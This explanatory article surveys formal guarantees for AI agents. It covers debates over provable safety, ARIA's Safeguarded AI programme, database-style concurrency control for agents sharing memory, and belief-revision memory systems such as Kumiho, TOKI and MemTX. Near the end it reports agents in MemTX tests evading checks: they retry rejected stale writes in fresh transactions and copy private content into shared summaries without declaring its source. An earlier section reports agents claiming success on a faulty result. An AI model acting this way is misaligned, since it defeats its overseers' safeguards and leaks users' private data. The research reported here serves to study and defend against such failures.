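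Their main argument is that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that specifications are difficult to write. Proving that a system never takes an action that might plausibly harm a person requires formal definitions of harm and causation, for which there are only theoretical proposals. They suggest using several specifications at once, in case any one of them is wrong.

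### Does the difficulty only move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks that large networks are far beyond what verifiers can handle and that much of the relevant science is unknown. Andrew Dickson similarly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

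Proponents answer that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. If a proof relies only on a temperature staying below 50 degrees, the model doesn't have to predict the temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler and safer controller if they diverge. They also say that a specification often needs only to define which states are forbidden, without formalizing human preferences in general. They accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

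The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesize DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they meant a proof that the machine makes only sequences on a list drawn up by a safety board. This is a good answer, because engineers could plausibly prove that. It also illustrates what Hatfield-Dodds describes, since the board would have to answer the hard biological question.

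Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a board can publish its list for other biologists to criticize, whereas nobody can inspect a large network's assessment of DNA in the same way. But the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, so it would be a mistake to describe the machine as provably safe for humans.

### Which objections apply to an agent that uses software tools?

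The problem of matching a specification to people's intentions applies in full to the airline's agent, as the refund formula shows. The objection about verifying large networks mostly does not, because the proofs concern the software around the model. How far the objection about the world model applies depends on the claim:

| Claim | What must match reality |
|---|---|
| The agent never calls the refund tool without a new approval | The log of calls and approvals |
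| The agent never cancels a booking after the passenger has flown | The log and the flown-status tool |
| The customer receives the right amount | The log, the refund tool's contract and the bank |
| The agent never harms anyone | A definition of harm and a model of everything the agent can affect |

The first claim needs almost no world model, and most rules that agent researchers have enforced so far are of this kind. The next two rely on contracts, which are small world models but much easier to check than a theory of biology. Engineers can read the tool's source code, test it and compare each result with the contract. They can also follow Acar and Goldweber's principle and include in the contract only the guarantees that the proof needs. Unknown science matters only for the fourth claim and for any agent that controls laboratory equipment or a power station.

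But an agent that acts only through software can still affect systems that aren't well understood. One critic of provable safety asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. This problem hardly arises for the airline's agent, because it has only a few tools with narrow contracts. For an agent with a web browser or unrestricted access to a command line, the contract could state that a request was sent, but not what the request will do to the system that receives it. Claims about the consequences of such an agent's actions face much the same objection as claims about the physical world.

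### ARIA's programme moves towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. When it began in mid-2024, its aims were to use frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in physical settings such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

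The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the strand that was to train specialized AI systems, because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the same abilities soon. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who now directs the programme, set out the new plan, which puts the £18 million from the cancelled strand into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

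ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now focusing on cybersecurity first. As of early December 2026, its page lists eight new projects with a total of £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to completion. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to the critics' arguments, but it moves the programme towards the area where objections about the world model are weakest. ARIA still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices later.

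The difficulty with specifications remains, and Ammann expects it to become more important. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore also funding work on tools to help people work out what they want and look for edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they have written. These tools are still goals, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

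## What goes wrong when several agents share a memory, and what has been proved to prevent it?

When several agents share a memory, one agent can act on a value that another has already changed. The example of the changed trip date by Khan goes like this:

| Step | Flight agent | Other agent | Trip date in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "14 June" | | 14 June |
| 2 | Generates the booking request | | 14 June |
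| 3 | Still generating | Changes the date | 21 June |
| 4 | Books a flight for 14 June | | 21 June |

Software around the model can prevent this, and Khan has machine-checked proofs for several methods. The ideas come mostly from databases, where programs have shared data for more than fifty years.

### What databases already guarantee

Sequential consistency, which Leslie Lamport defined in 1979, requires individual reads and writes to appear to happen one at a time. It does not rule out the wrong booking, because the steps in the table did happen one at a time.

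*Serializability* applies the same idea to whole transactions. The result must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Kapali Eswaran and colleagues published the classic account in 1976, along with a method for achieving it called *two-phase locking*. In the usual version, a transaction locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. *Optimistic concurrency control*, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed in 1981, uses no locks. Before a transaction takes effect, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has changed, and restarts the transaction if so.

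Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded two agents breaking serializability on a live computer cluster in *CoAgent*. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, while the other was making a test copy of one of those services. The copying agent read the service's version before the repair, and the repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, so the copy was left on the faulty version. Both agents reported success. If they had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

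*Snapshot isolation*, which Hal Berenson and colleagues described in 1995, is a weaker isolation level. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and if two overlapping transactions write to the same item, only one can take effect. Snapshot isolation would not have prevented the faulty copy, because the two agents wrote to different items. In this kind of failure, called *write skew*, each transaction reads something that the other changes, they write to different items, and the result differs from running them one after the other in either order. In 2008, Michael Cahill and colleagues showed how to add checks that make snapshot isolation serializable.

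The wrong booking is a different kind of problem because it is serializable, meaning that the result is the same as if the flight agent had booked 14 June and the other agent had changed the date afterwards. Khan therefore needs a stricter rule requiring that the values an agent read are still current when its action takes effect.

### Why agents strain these methods

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent can spend minutes generating text between a read and a write. Lyu and colleagues tested classical database methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. With two-phase locking, the agents read widely at the start and so took many locks. On average, they ended up each waiting for a lock the other held 0.81 times per trial, and the pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked one after the other. With optimistic control, the agents had to start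 again 0.95 times per trial, used 1.83 times as many tokens, and were slower than when working in turn. With no coordination they were fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly.

Khan adds two more differences. First, the set of tools an agent can use may change while it is generating, which has no counterpart in the classical theory. Second, a database can undo a failed transaction, but nobody can undo a sent email, and a payment may be hard to reverse.

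It is also hard to know what an agent has read, because it can use something still in its context from several steps ago without requesting it from the memory again. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reconstructs each agent's reads from its requests to a memory server. On the main workload, the requests within a single step accounted for only 26.1% of the items the agents used in that step. A log of the whole session covered 99.8% of the items the agents said they had used, but they often named items they had not used. After correcting for this, Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. S-Bus has a machine-checked proof that it rejects writes based on outdated reads, but the proof covers only reads that the server recorded.

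### Five kinds of failure

In Khan's main model, each operation has three phases. The agent reads some items and the current list of tools, generates its output, and then writes its results to memory all at once. Khan defines five anomalies:

- *Stale generation* is the booking failure. Operation i reads an item, another agent's operation j changes it to a different value, and only then does i write its results. In symbols, read(i) < write(j) < write(i).
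- A *phantom tool* is one that disappears between planning and use. For example, the flight agent plans to call a seat-selection tool, and somebody removes the tool before the agent calls it.
- A *causal cascade* happens when the system undoes an operation but leaves others that depended on it. Suppose one agent writes "stop over in Chicago", a second reads this and reserves a hotel there, and the system then cancels the first agent's operation. The hotel reservation remains.
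- *Tool-effect reordering* means that an agent issues several calls in one order and their effects happen in another. An agent might ask to charge a card and then issue a ticket, and the ticket might be issued first.
- A *split view* requires a memory with several copies. Two agents read the same item from different copies and get different values because one copy is behind.

Giving each agent an accurate snapshot does not prevent stale generation. For example, the date was still 14 June when the flight agent read it. Khan used the model checker TLC to find a history in which every read was correct at the time but stale generation still occurred.

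### Four levels of protection

Khan arranges the guarantees in levels. L0 excludes nothing, and each higher level excludes one more anomaly while keeping the protections below it:

| Level | Newly excluded | Method | Strongest form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Stale generation | Lock items before reading, or check them before writing | Reference runtimes |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Cancel everything that depended on a cancelled operation | Executable prototype |
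| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order the agent issued the calls | Executable prototype |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Check or preserve the tool's definition | Executable prototype |
| None | Split view | Read only from the main copy | Abstract model |

The levels add four protections in an order chosen for convenience. Khan says that all 24 possible orders are equally valid. A system that prevents phantom tools but not stale generation doesn't match any of the levels. Split view has no level because the levels assume a single copy of the memory.

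The three L1 runtimes, the software that manages the agents' access to memory, are Khan's own reference programs. Khan calls them "deployed", but they are not products that other people use. One locks items before an agent reads them. Another checks before each write that everything the agent read is still current. Khan proved that neither allows stale generation. The third skips the check when an operation writes nothing, so its proof holds only if every operation writes something.

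Most of these proofs are about a formal description that mirrors the data in the Rust programs. They show that each step in the description matches a step of a simpler machine that is proved safe. Khan verified the executable code itself for the function that decides whether a write may go ahead.

**Executable prototypes.** For each operation, the L2 prototype records every earlier operation it depends on, directly or indirectly. When the system cancels an operation, it also cancels every operation that depends on it. In 3,000 simulated chains of dependent operations, cascades occurred every time without this rule and never with it. Khan also replayed 600 sessions with three language models, in which a supervising agent could retract another agent's plan. The supervisors retracted 120 plans, and the rule prevented a cascade each time. These tests used a different program from the one Khan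 verified, though both follow the same rules. Cancelling an operation cannot recall an email it has already sent.

For L3, let cₖ be the time when the kth call finishes. The runtime releases that call's effect at

rₖ = max(c₁, …, cₖ)

The time rₖ is when the kth call and all earlier ones have finished. Since rₖ never decreases as k grows, no call's effect occurs before that of an earlier call, however long each call takes. But this works only if the runtime can hold an effect back after the call finishes. An email takes effect when the tool sends it, so the runtime has to delay the call itself.

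The L4 proofs cover two methods. The runtime can check just before the call that the tool still exists and has the same definition, or it can keep the definition the agent saw when it planned the call. The second method ensures the call matches the plan, but it can't keep an outside service running after its provider shuts it down.

For split view, Khan proved that two reads from the main copy at the same version always return the same value. The proof uses an abstract model that has only one item and one main copy, and no executable version.

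Together the proofs consist of 274 *obligations*, separate statements that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checked without errors. This count reflects the amount of work more than the strength of the guarantees. The proofs rely on Verus, its solver and its standard library, two assumptions about how the proofs represent names and empty values, and three unproved statements about the locks in Rust's standard library. The L1 proofs also assume that the runtime knows everything the agent read, which the S-Bus measurements suggest is often untrue.

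### How often agents run into these failures

Khan first looked for stale generation in three workloads, with 100 GPT-4o sessions each. It occurred in 100% of sessions where two agents edited and reviewed one document, 35% of those where three agents handled a support ticket, and 1% of those where one agent planned and another carried out the plan. Khan had designed the first workload to guarantee stale generation and the last to suppress it, so the percentages are a test of the detector and not an estimate of how common stale generation is.

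In a second round of 900 sessions, locking eliminated stale generation in all three workloads. Snapshot isolation eliminated it in two but left it in 3% of support-ticket sessions. In those sessions, an agent read an old version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything to memory, so the runtime never checked what the agent had read.

More realistic tests suggest that stale generation depends almost entirely on how a system is built. Khan ran six scenarios based on published templates for agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. It also did not occur in any of 600 existing traces from other researchers' multi-agent systems, although Khan could convert only 48% of that collection into a usable form. Most of these systems pass messages or keep agents'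 data separate, so their agents have little shared data to conflict over.

The best evidence from real software concerns simpler faults. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users saw a to-do list during a run, but it disappeared when the run finished. A later step had returned an empty value for the list, and LangGraph, the underlying framework, keeps only the latest write by default. This is a *lost update*, in which one write silently erases another. Khan reproduced it and showed that the list remains if LangGraph uses deer-flow's *reducer*, a function that combines the old and new values. Khan also proved, for a model of LangGraph's update rule, that a reducer that always appends never loses a contribution. In deer-flow, the fix then conflicted with another component that declared the same list with a different type.

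Lost updates also occur in Letta, the memory system that offers no contract for concurrent edits. When Khan had four agents add to one shared memory block at the same time, 18 of 24 additions disappeared. But Letta gives each agent the current block every time the agent generates, so agents do not keep working from an old version. Khan has not found a deployed framework that allows stale generation exactly as defined.

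Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph too. Agents had to create a database, run three preparatory steps and then send live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls at once, in the right order, but LangGraph ran them concurrently. The effects occurred out of order in 22 of 30 runs, and the system could send traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation record still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. Running the calls one at a time fixed the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued its calls one at a time and never triggered it. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the 22 in 30 result does not show how often this happens in practice.

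### What prevention costs

Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens than no protection on the planning workload, with no clear difference on the other two. The 8% comes from runs in which Khan made 5% of writes fail on purpose, so it reflects a chosen failure rate rather than real conflicts. Khan also describes the snapshot isolation used in the main overhead comparison in two ways, as skipping the check for operations that write nothing in one section and as the fully serializable version in another. The low overhead may therefore be that of the weaker version.

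On the support-ticket workload, where agents often had to wait for one another, locking cost 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the other two workloads, locking cost about the same as no protection.

Khan then varied how often agents collided and found that the extra tokens under snapshot isolation were close to

108% × a

where a is the share of attempts that the runtime rejected. If it rejects one attempt in ten, the agents use about 11% more tokens, and if it rejects half, about 54% more. This fits reasonably well with the 83% increase that Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic control on tasks designed to conflict. Checking is therefore cheap when agents rarely touch the same items, and expensive when they often do.

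### When the same input can give different outputs

Khan assumes that the same input always produces the same output. This is false for most agents, but the proofs do not rely on it. They allow an agent to write any value, so a runtime that prevents stale generation also prevents it when the model's output is random.

The assumption affects how to interpret an alarm. The detector can establish that the flight agent read "14 June" and that another agent changed the date before the booking went through, but not that the flight agent would have acted differently if it had read "21 June". Rerunning a deterministic model once with the new date would settle this, but with a random model one can only ask how likely a different decision is.

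Khan estimated this by replacing the old value with the new one and running the agents again. In a task with three possible priorities for a ticket, the decision changed in 75% of 200 cases. In the recorded sessions, it depended on the agent's role:

| Role | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer of a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

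A language model judged whether the written decisions differed, and a person who checked 60 of its verdicts agreed with 59. Many alarms are therefore harmless, and an operator could reasonably respond to the reviewer's alarms and ignore the editor's.

Khan says that when outputs are random, the detector only finds candidates for investigation. If it raises no alarm in one run, the next run may still go wrong, because the model may call its tools in a different order. Khan leaves open how to prove a limit on the probability of failure.

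The argument that this screening misses no harmful case also has a gap, because it assumes that a model always makes the same decision from identical inputs. This is false for a model that samples at random, unless the random choices are also held fixed, though Khan calls it trivially true. The editor's 100 unchanged decisions suggest that randomness had little effect in these tests, but it could matter more at a higher sampling temperature.

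### Blocking only the changes that matter

A runtime could avoid many unnecessary restarts by blocking an action only when a change makes it unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two checks that a database can make just before a write. A *version check* blocks the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it, while a *condition check* blocks the write if the facts that make it safe no longer hold.

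Suppose an agent wants to release a dataset that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note to the record, the version check blocks the release, but the condition check allows it. If the dataset then fails validation, both checks block the release. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the writes and the condition check blocked none. Over all the scripted trials, the safe completion rate was 38.1% with the version check and 74.4% with the condition check.

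Neither check allowed an unsafe write under the conditions that Zheng and colleagues specified. But when they added five hazards that those conditions did not cover, the condition check missed all five. That check needs a complete list of what makes an action safe, and such a list is hard to write, like other specifications.

The same study found an easily avoided mistake in systems that ask the language model to repeat the version number it read and then compare that number with the current one. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the new version. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when the software recorded the version number itself.

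CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, lets the language model decide whether a change matters. It ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which redoes only the affected steps. CoAgent undoes writes that arrive in the wrong order, using a reverse action prepared beforehand. Actions that have no reverse, such as payments, wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

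In the example of the faulty copy, CoAgent notified the second agent that the service's version had changed, and the agent corrected the copy with one command. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents worked in turn and 63.7 seconds with optimistic control. Across all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

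Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result always matches the ranking, but nobody has checked it by machine. The proof also assumes that an agent notified of a change correctly judges what the change affects and repairs whatever is affected. The model they used, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged what was affected in 5 of 100 trials. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than Khan's L1 guarantee, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but Lyu's method wastes much less work when agents often conflict.

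### Merging everyone's edits

Another option is to let all the writes succeed and merge them. *Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs), which Marc Shapiro and colleagues formalized in 2011, give each participant a copy of the data and define a merge that does not depend on the order of edits, so copies that have received the same edits are identical. For a list of cities to visit, the merge could keep every city that anyone has added.

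Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, used CRDTs to let up to five agents write one program together. The agents' copies of the program converged in all 600 trials, as the theory guarantees. But converged copies can still contain mistakes, such as two agents defining the same variable. Based on an inspection of 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such conflicts. The same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate, so the true rate is unclear. Parallel work ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower than sequential work, depending on the task.

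CodeCRDT also has a protocol to stop two agents from doing the same task. An agent writes its name next to the task, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. Pugachev sketches a proof that at most one agent can succeed, because all copies eventually agree on one name. The proof requires the copies to agree before the wait ends, but Pugachev reports that updates take 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile. If two agents claim a task at the same moment and their updates take 200 milliseconds, each still finds its own name after 50, and both start work.

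CRDTs would not prevent the wrong booking either. Every copy of the trip date would soon read 21 June, but the flight would still be booked for the 14th. Khan therefore places CodeCRDT at L0, but notes that convergence is a separate kind of guarantee and that L0 does not mean "worst". In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), coding agents share merged files and can claim a file before working on it. Cho and Lee conclude that the coordination matters more than the merge.

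Preserving every agent's writes can make a shared text worse. In the S-Bus tests, when several agents wrote one text together, the result contradicted itself in 100% of runs with isolation and 85.6% without it. Isolation preserved all contributions, including conflicting ones, while some were lost without it. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes to its own part of the memory.

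### Controlling who can read what

None of these methods limits which agents may read an item. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that stores each item with its writer, origin, time and *scope* (the agents allowed to see it). Under its main access rule, the service returns an item to an agent only if the agent's permissions cover the item's scope. The paper states this rule formally but does not prove that the service enforces it.

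MemClaw's developers tested the live service themselves. They could trace all 50 chains of four linked items back to their origins. Agents succeeded in 117 of 120 attempts to find a fact that a teammate had just stored, and agents on other teams found none in 80 attempts. New items were searchable as soon as the write finished. The median write took about 1.8 seconds, but under heavy load the slowest 1% took 19 seconds or more.

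A separate test of the access rule found that an agent with no permission to read other teams' items could still fetch one if it had the item's identifier. The code for direct lookups checked which customer the agent belonged to but not which team. Searches filtered to the searcher's own team also returned another team's item in 72 of 164 tests, though those tests used a key with access to all of the customer's data. The developers fixed the direct lookup a day after the test, and a new test found no leaks in 36 attempts.

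A proof of the access rule would have exposed the missing check if it covered every way of reading an item. The rule is realistic to verify because it concerns a short piece of ordinary code and requires no assumptions about a language model.

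## Can a guarantee cover contradictions between remembered facts?

A guarantee can cover contradictions that a program finds by comparing records, but not those that depend on what the records mean. Suppose an agent stores "the user is free on Friday afternoon" and later stores "the user has a flight on Friday at 2 pm". Each write runs alone, takes effect as a whole and reaches every other agent in the right order. The history is serializable, yet the two notes can't both be true. A database rejects only data that breaks a declared rule, and nobody declared a rule connecting flights with free time.

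### The AGM theory of belief revision

The standard theory of how to absorb conflicting information is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from them. There are three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + A, adds A and its consequences and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ A, removes enough beliefs that A no longer follows.
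- *Revision*, K ∗ A, adds A and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Revision combines the other two, since the agent can first give up "not A" and then add A:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give an example that shows how this works. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, it follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Now the agent learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Expansion would leave it with a contradiction, from which classical logic lets it derive anything at all. Revision goes like this:

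1. **Contract.** The old beliefs imply that Massaguassú is not in Brazil, so the agent must give up at least one of the three. Suppose it is least sure that the men are compatriots. It drops that belief, along with the conclusion about Portugal.
2. **Expand.** The agent adds that Massaguassú is in Brazil, and can now conclude that Pedro was born in Brazil.

Logic doesn't determine which of the three beliefs the agent should give up. AGM assumes that the agent already has some way to choose, such as a ranking of how firmly it holds each belief.

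The theory's postulates state what any rational change of belief must satisfy. These matter most here:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success (K∗2) | The agent believes the new information | A ∈ K ∗ A |
| Inclusion (K∗3) | It adds only A and what follows from A and the old beliefs | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A |
| Vacuity (K∗4) | If A contradicts nothing, it keeps every old belief | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K ∗ A |
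| Consistency (K∗5) | The result is consistent unless A contradicts itself | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A |
| Extensionality (K∗6) | Wording makes no difference | If A and B are equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B |
| Recovery (contraction) | Giving up A and adding it back restores every old belief | K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A |

Two further postulates, K∗7 and K∗8, relate revising by "A and B" to revising by A and then adding B. The *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) stresses that the postulates describe rational revision, so real cases may violate them.

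Recovery is the most disputed postulate. In a well-known example by Sven Ove Hansson, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son, then learns that the book is fiction and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Recovery would bring back the belief in a son, for which there is still no evidence.

The success postulate is awkward for an agent's memory because it requires the agent to believe whatever arrives last, even a mistake or a lie. Almeida and Casals add that exact revision is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case, and that the theory offers little guidance on where the ranking of beliefs should come from. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that one agent's successful revision doesn't repair another's inconsistent beliefs. AGM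 also suits an agent learning more about a fixed world better than one whose world is changing, as when a customer moves house and an address that was correct goes out of date.

### Kumiho's claim to satisfy the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to a memory system called Kumiho. Each topic is an *item* with a chain of *revisions* that never change, and a movable *tag* marks the current revision. The agent's beliefs are the contents of all tagged revisions. If a user who liked warm colors now prefers cool ones, Kumiho adds a revision, links it to the one it replaces and moves the tag. The old preference stays in the history.

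Park claims to prove K∗2 to K∗6 for these finite sets of stored statements. Park also claims to prove two of Hansson's postulates, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which require that any belief lost when A is given up helped to imply A. K∗7 and K∗8 remain open. Park deliberately rejects Recovery. If one revision holds A, B and C, giving up A removes the tag from all three, and adding A back does not restore B and C.

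The proofs use a very simple logic in which no stored fact implies or contradicts another. Consistency therefore guarantees very little, because even "prefers warm tones" and "prefers cool tones" count as compatible. Kumiho also violates Vacuity in this case, because Vacuity requires the agent to keep both compatible preferences and Kumiho drops the old one. Park treats a similar change, from blue to black as a favorite color, as a contradiction, so Vacuity doesn't apply. But then the proof of Consistency fails, since it assumes that different facts never contradict. A rule allowing only one current value per topic would fix this, but Park lists such rules among those the logic can't express.

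Relevance has a similar problem. Removing A also removes B and C, although they play no part in implying A. In the proof, Park treats sharing a revision with A as enough to satisfy the postulate. Storing one belief per revision, which Park offers as an option, would satisfy Relevance and Core-Retainment, but it would also satisfy Recovery. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's compliance tests, which is decent evidence that the software works as Park designed it, but not that the postulates hold.

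Park assumes that the language model has already turned the conversation into suitable facts. Kumiho therefore shares MemState's weakness. If the model files the new color preference under a new item, both the old and new preferences stay current. The agent may also read information that isn't part of its official beliefs. After a user corrected a favorite color from blue to black, a search returned both colors, with blue ranked first. Kumiho relies on the agent's prompt to make the model prefer the newer one.

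### TOKI: when a fact holds and when someone recorded it

Wang's TOKI system (June 2026) records both when a fact holds (its *valid time*) and when the store treated it as current (its *system time*). If somebody changes Alice's medication from penicillin to amoxicillin on 15 April, the agent can still look up which drug the store listed as current on 10 April, which matters if someone asks why the agent acted as it did that day.

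TOKI has four operators for resolving such a contradiction. Each needs a minimum isolation level:

| Operator | What happens to Alice's record | Isolation required |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Amoxicillin replaces penicillin | No reading of uncommitted writes |
| Evidence-weighted | The fact with higher confidence wins | Snapshot isolation |
| Await confirmation | A clinician decides | No reading of uncommitted writes, plus a logged reply |
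| Rule | The hospital's drug policy decides | Serializable access to the table of rules |

The losing fact is kept in an audit row. As printed, though, the algorithm retires the whole penicillin record instead of ending it on the day Alice switched. If she did take penicillin in March, the current view no longer includes that, and the agent has to look in the history to find it.

Wang's main soundness theorem is that an isolation level prevents a given set of concurrency faults exactly when it is at least as strong as the level those faults require. Other theorems establish that audit rows preserve the origin of every fact rejected in a conflict, and that a sequence of operators needs the strictest level required by any operator in it. None of these theorems establishes that the correct fact is the one kept.

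This matters most when a language model picks the winner. If the model chooses amoxicillin with probability p, two independent calls disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is 18% when p is 0.9. TOKI therefore logs the first verdict, together with the facts, the prompt, the model version and its settings, and reuses it whenever the same case comes up. In Wang's tests, TOKI never contradicted itself in 245 pairs of calls, while versions without the log did so in 17% to 20% of pairs. The model itself is as random as before, and the log preserves a wrong verdict as faithfully as a right one. Wang makes no claim that TOKI gives agents better answers, and a small comparison with three other memory systems found no clear difference.

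TOKI compares only facts that share a predicate, so it accepts both "Alice is allergic to penicillin" and "Alice's medication is amoxicillin", although amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

### MemTX: from a stored note to a refund

TOKI resolves contradictions when a fact is written to memory. *MemTX*, from July 2026, also restricts what the agent may do while a belief is unsettled, and repairs the memory if the belief later proves wrong. A record normally passes through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. It can also end up *quarantined* (it failed a check), *superseded* (a newer value replaced it) or *revoked* (somebody permanently withdrew it).

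In the researchers' example, a support agent looks up order 841 and the tool reports that it qualifies for a refund.

**Staging.** The agent opens a transaction, which takes a snapshot of the memory, and adds the belief as tentative. Other agents normally can't see it yet. The record includes the belief's source, the writer's confidence in it, who may read it, when it is valid and which other records it came from.

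**Committing.** The belief then has to pass four checks:

1. *Evidence.* The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9.
2. *Validity.* The present moment falls within the period for which the record is valid.
3. *Conflict.* If another agent has committed a different value for the same field since the snapshot, the new record is stale and fails, however authoritative its source. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between sources goes to the user. Values for separate periods can coexist. This check also stops a record from republishing private information to a wider audience.
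4. *Dependencies.* Nothing that the record derives from is awaiting revocation.

A record that passes becomes committed. It becomes action-safe only if the transaction declared at the start that it would act outside the system.

A gate blocks every irreversible call, such as a refund, while any tentative record from outside the transaction's snapshot is pending, including the agent's own. A stronger form of the gate also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record if the transaction declared an outside action.

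If the lookup tool was wrong and somebody revokes the belief, MemTX follows the recorded links to repair the memory. It revokes beliefs derived from the wrong one and quarantines summaries that used it. If an action based on the belief can be reversed, MemTX logs a duty to reverse it. The money from the refund has already gone, so MemTX can only record the refund as a "leaked" effect.

MemTX has two *invariants*, properties that must hold in every reachable state. First, an irreversible call runs exactly when the gate's conditions hold. Second, after a retraction, nothing derived from the retracted record remains active, and every derived action has a log entry.

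The first invariant guarantees less than it seems to. If the belief about order 841 fails and the agent abandons it, no tentative record remains, so the weaker gate allows the refund even though nothing supports it. The stronger gate requires an action-safe record, but that record could be unrelated to the refund, such as the customer's postal address.

The researchers checked the invariants on the running program, using 10,000 random histories and then an exhaustive search of 5,530,160 states. The search covered up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, and found no violations within those limits. The checking did expose a defect in MemTX, which could fail to repair records that depended on an aborted transaction. The researchers kept that case as a permanent test.

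They also compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 tasks, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were legitimate tasks that an overcautious system would block:

| Model | MemTX | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% |

In 24 further refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that never led to a harmful refund with any model. However, the researchers designed the tasks around the six kinds of failure that MemTX targets, and they reimplemented the competing systems themselves.

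They also say that these tests with language models used only the weaker gate, because every transaction was low-risk or medium-risk. On the 90 tasks, removing the gate made no difference, while removing the conflict check, the privacy check or the repair step lowered the score by about 11 percentage points in each case. In separate runs, the researchers applied the stronger gate to every transaction. This changed little for the four stronger models when the store already held action-safe records. With a new store, it led to 13 to 17 more failures on 56 harder tasks.

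On those harder tasks, the agent also got around the checks in two ways. After MemTX rejected a stale write, the agent sometimes tried again in a new transaction. The new snapshot already included the rival value, so the write no longer counted as stale and could win if its source had enough authority. In other cases, the agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. Every method failed in all of these cases because none could trace the content without a recorded link to its source.

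### When the model rewrites its own notes

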